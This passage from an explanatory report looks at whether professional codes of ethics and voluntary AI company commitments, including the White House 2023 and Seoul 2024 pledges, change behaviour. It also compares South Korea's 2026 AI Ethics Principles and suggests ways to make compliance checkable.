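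The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. In one, participants could either copy work data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment's groups were small, so it could have missed a modest effect. In a situation about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two options, compared with 59% of those who didn't see it, but even that gap could be due to chance. The answers were also hypothetical, and participants read the code once rather than working under it for years. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect.

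One situation put to the students resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers had programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, while some of the others would. The two groups were not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Still, the result suggests that the Science Ministry's promised guide should include real cases and their consequences, such as the case of Lee Luda.

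### What goes with compliance

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suited to each company's role, and publicly verifiable. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. No company in their study signed a precise version of a promise while a similar company signed a vague one.

The data suggest that making a commitment specific isn't enough to get companies to carry it out. Running a programme to detect insider threats is a fairly specific task, yet only Anthropic showed that it had one. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, which is also a specific task but much easier than guarding against one's own staff.

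The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Membership and early signing may have encouraged compliance, but the forum's members are also among the largest AI developers, and their higher scores may reflect having the most staff to do the work and write about it. Inflection, which signed in the first group but did not belong to the forum, scored 37%.

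Studies of public reporting have a similar problem. A company that publishes more will score higher in any study based on published documents, even if it behaves no better. Public reporting makes conduct easier to check, but these studies cannot show that it improves conduct. There is even less evidence on outside checks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that some frameworks lacked truly independent audits, so there was little to compare.

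The table sets the AI Ethics Principles beside the two sets of commitments.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | AI Ethics Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies that signed** | 16 | 20 | None |
| **Most checkable task** | Offer rewards for reporting faults | Publish a safety framework | Set a minimum level of performance |
| **Deadline** | None, but companies were to start immediately | February 2025 | None |
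| **What companies publish** | Their models' abilities, limits and safety tests | The framework | Information about their AI, but no account of how they follow the principles |
| **Who checks compliance** | Independent researchers | Independent researchers | Nobody named |
| **Known result** | Average score of 53% | 12 of 20 published a framework | None yet |

The principles' main weakness may be that no company has promised to follow them, because the South Korean government addressed them to everyone. A researcher could still score Kakao or Naver against them, but either company could reply that it never agreed to them. Companies' own principles are better in this respect, because a company that publishes principles has at least promised to follow them.

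The principles partly include the other features. According to PyTorchKR's copy of the text, providers should record their main decisions. An auditor could use these records, but providers are not asked to publish them or show them to anyone. Government and society are to study how AI performs in practice and share their findings, but providers are not asked to give researchers access, so such studies would depend on the companies' goodwill. The government has also promised to review the principles regularly, but this does not include checking whether anyone follows them.

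The promised self-checklists could show outsiders whether companies follow the principles, but only if companies publish their answers. They could also publish the test results behind each answer and let the AI Safety Institute verify a few. California requires its largest developers to publish a safety framework and, according to Stelling and colleagues, can fine them up to US$1 million for violating it. South Korea would need a new law to do the same, but companies can publish their answers without one. If they already do everything in the principles, as the industry official suggested, showing it should take little extra work.
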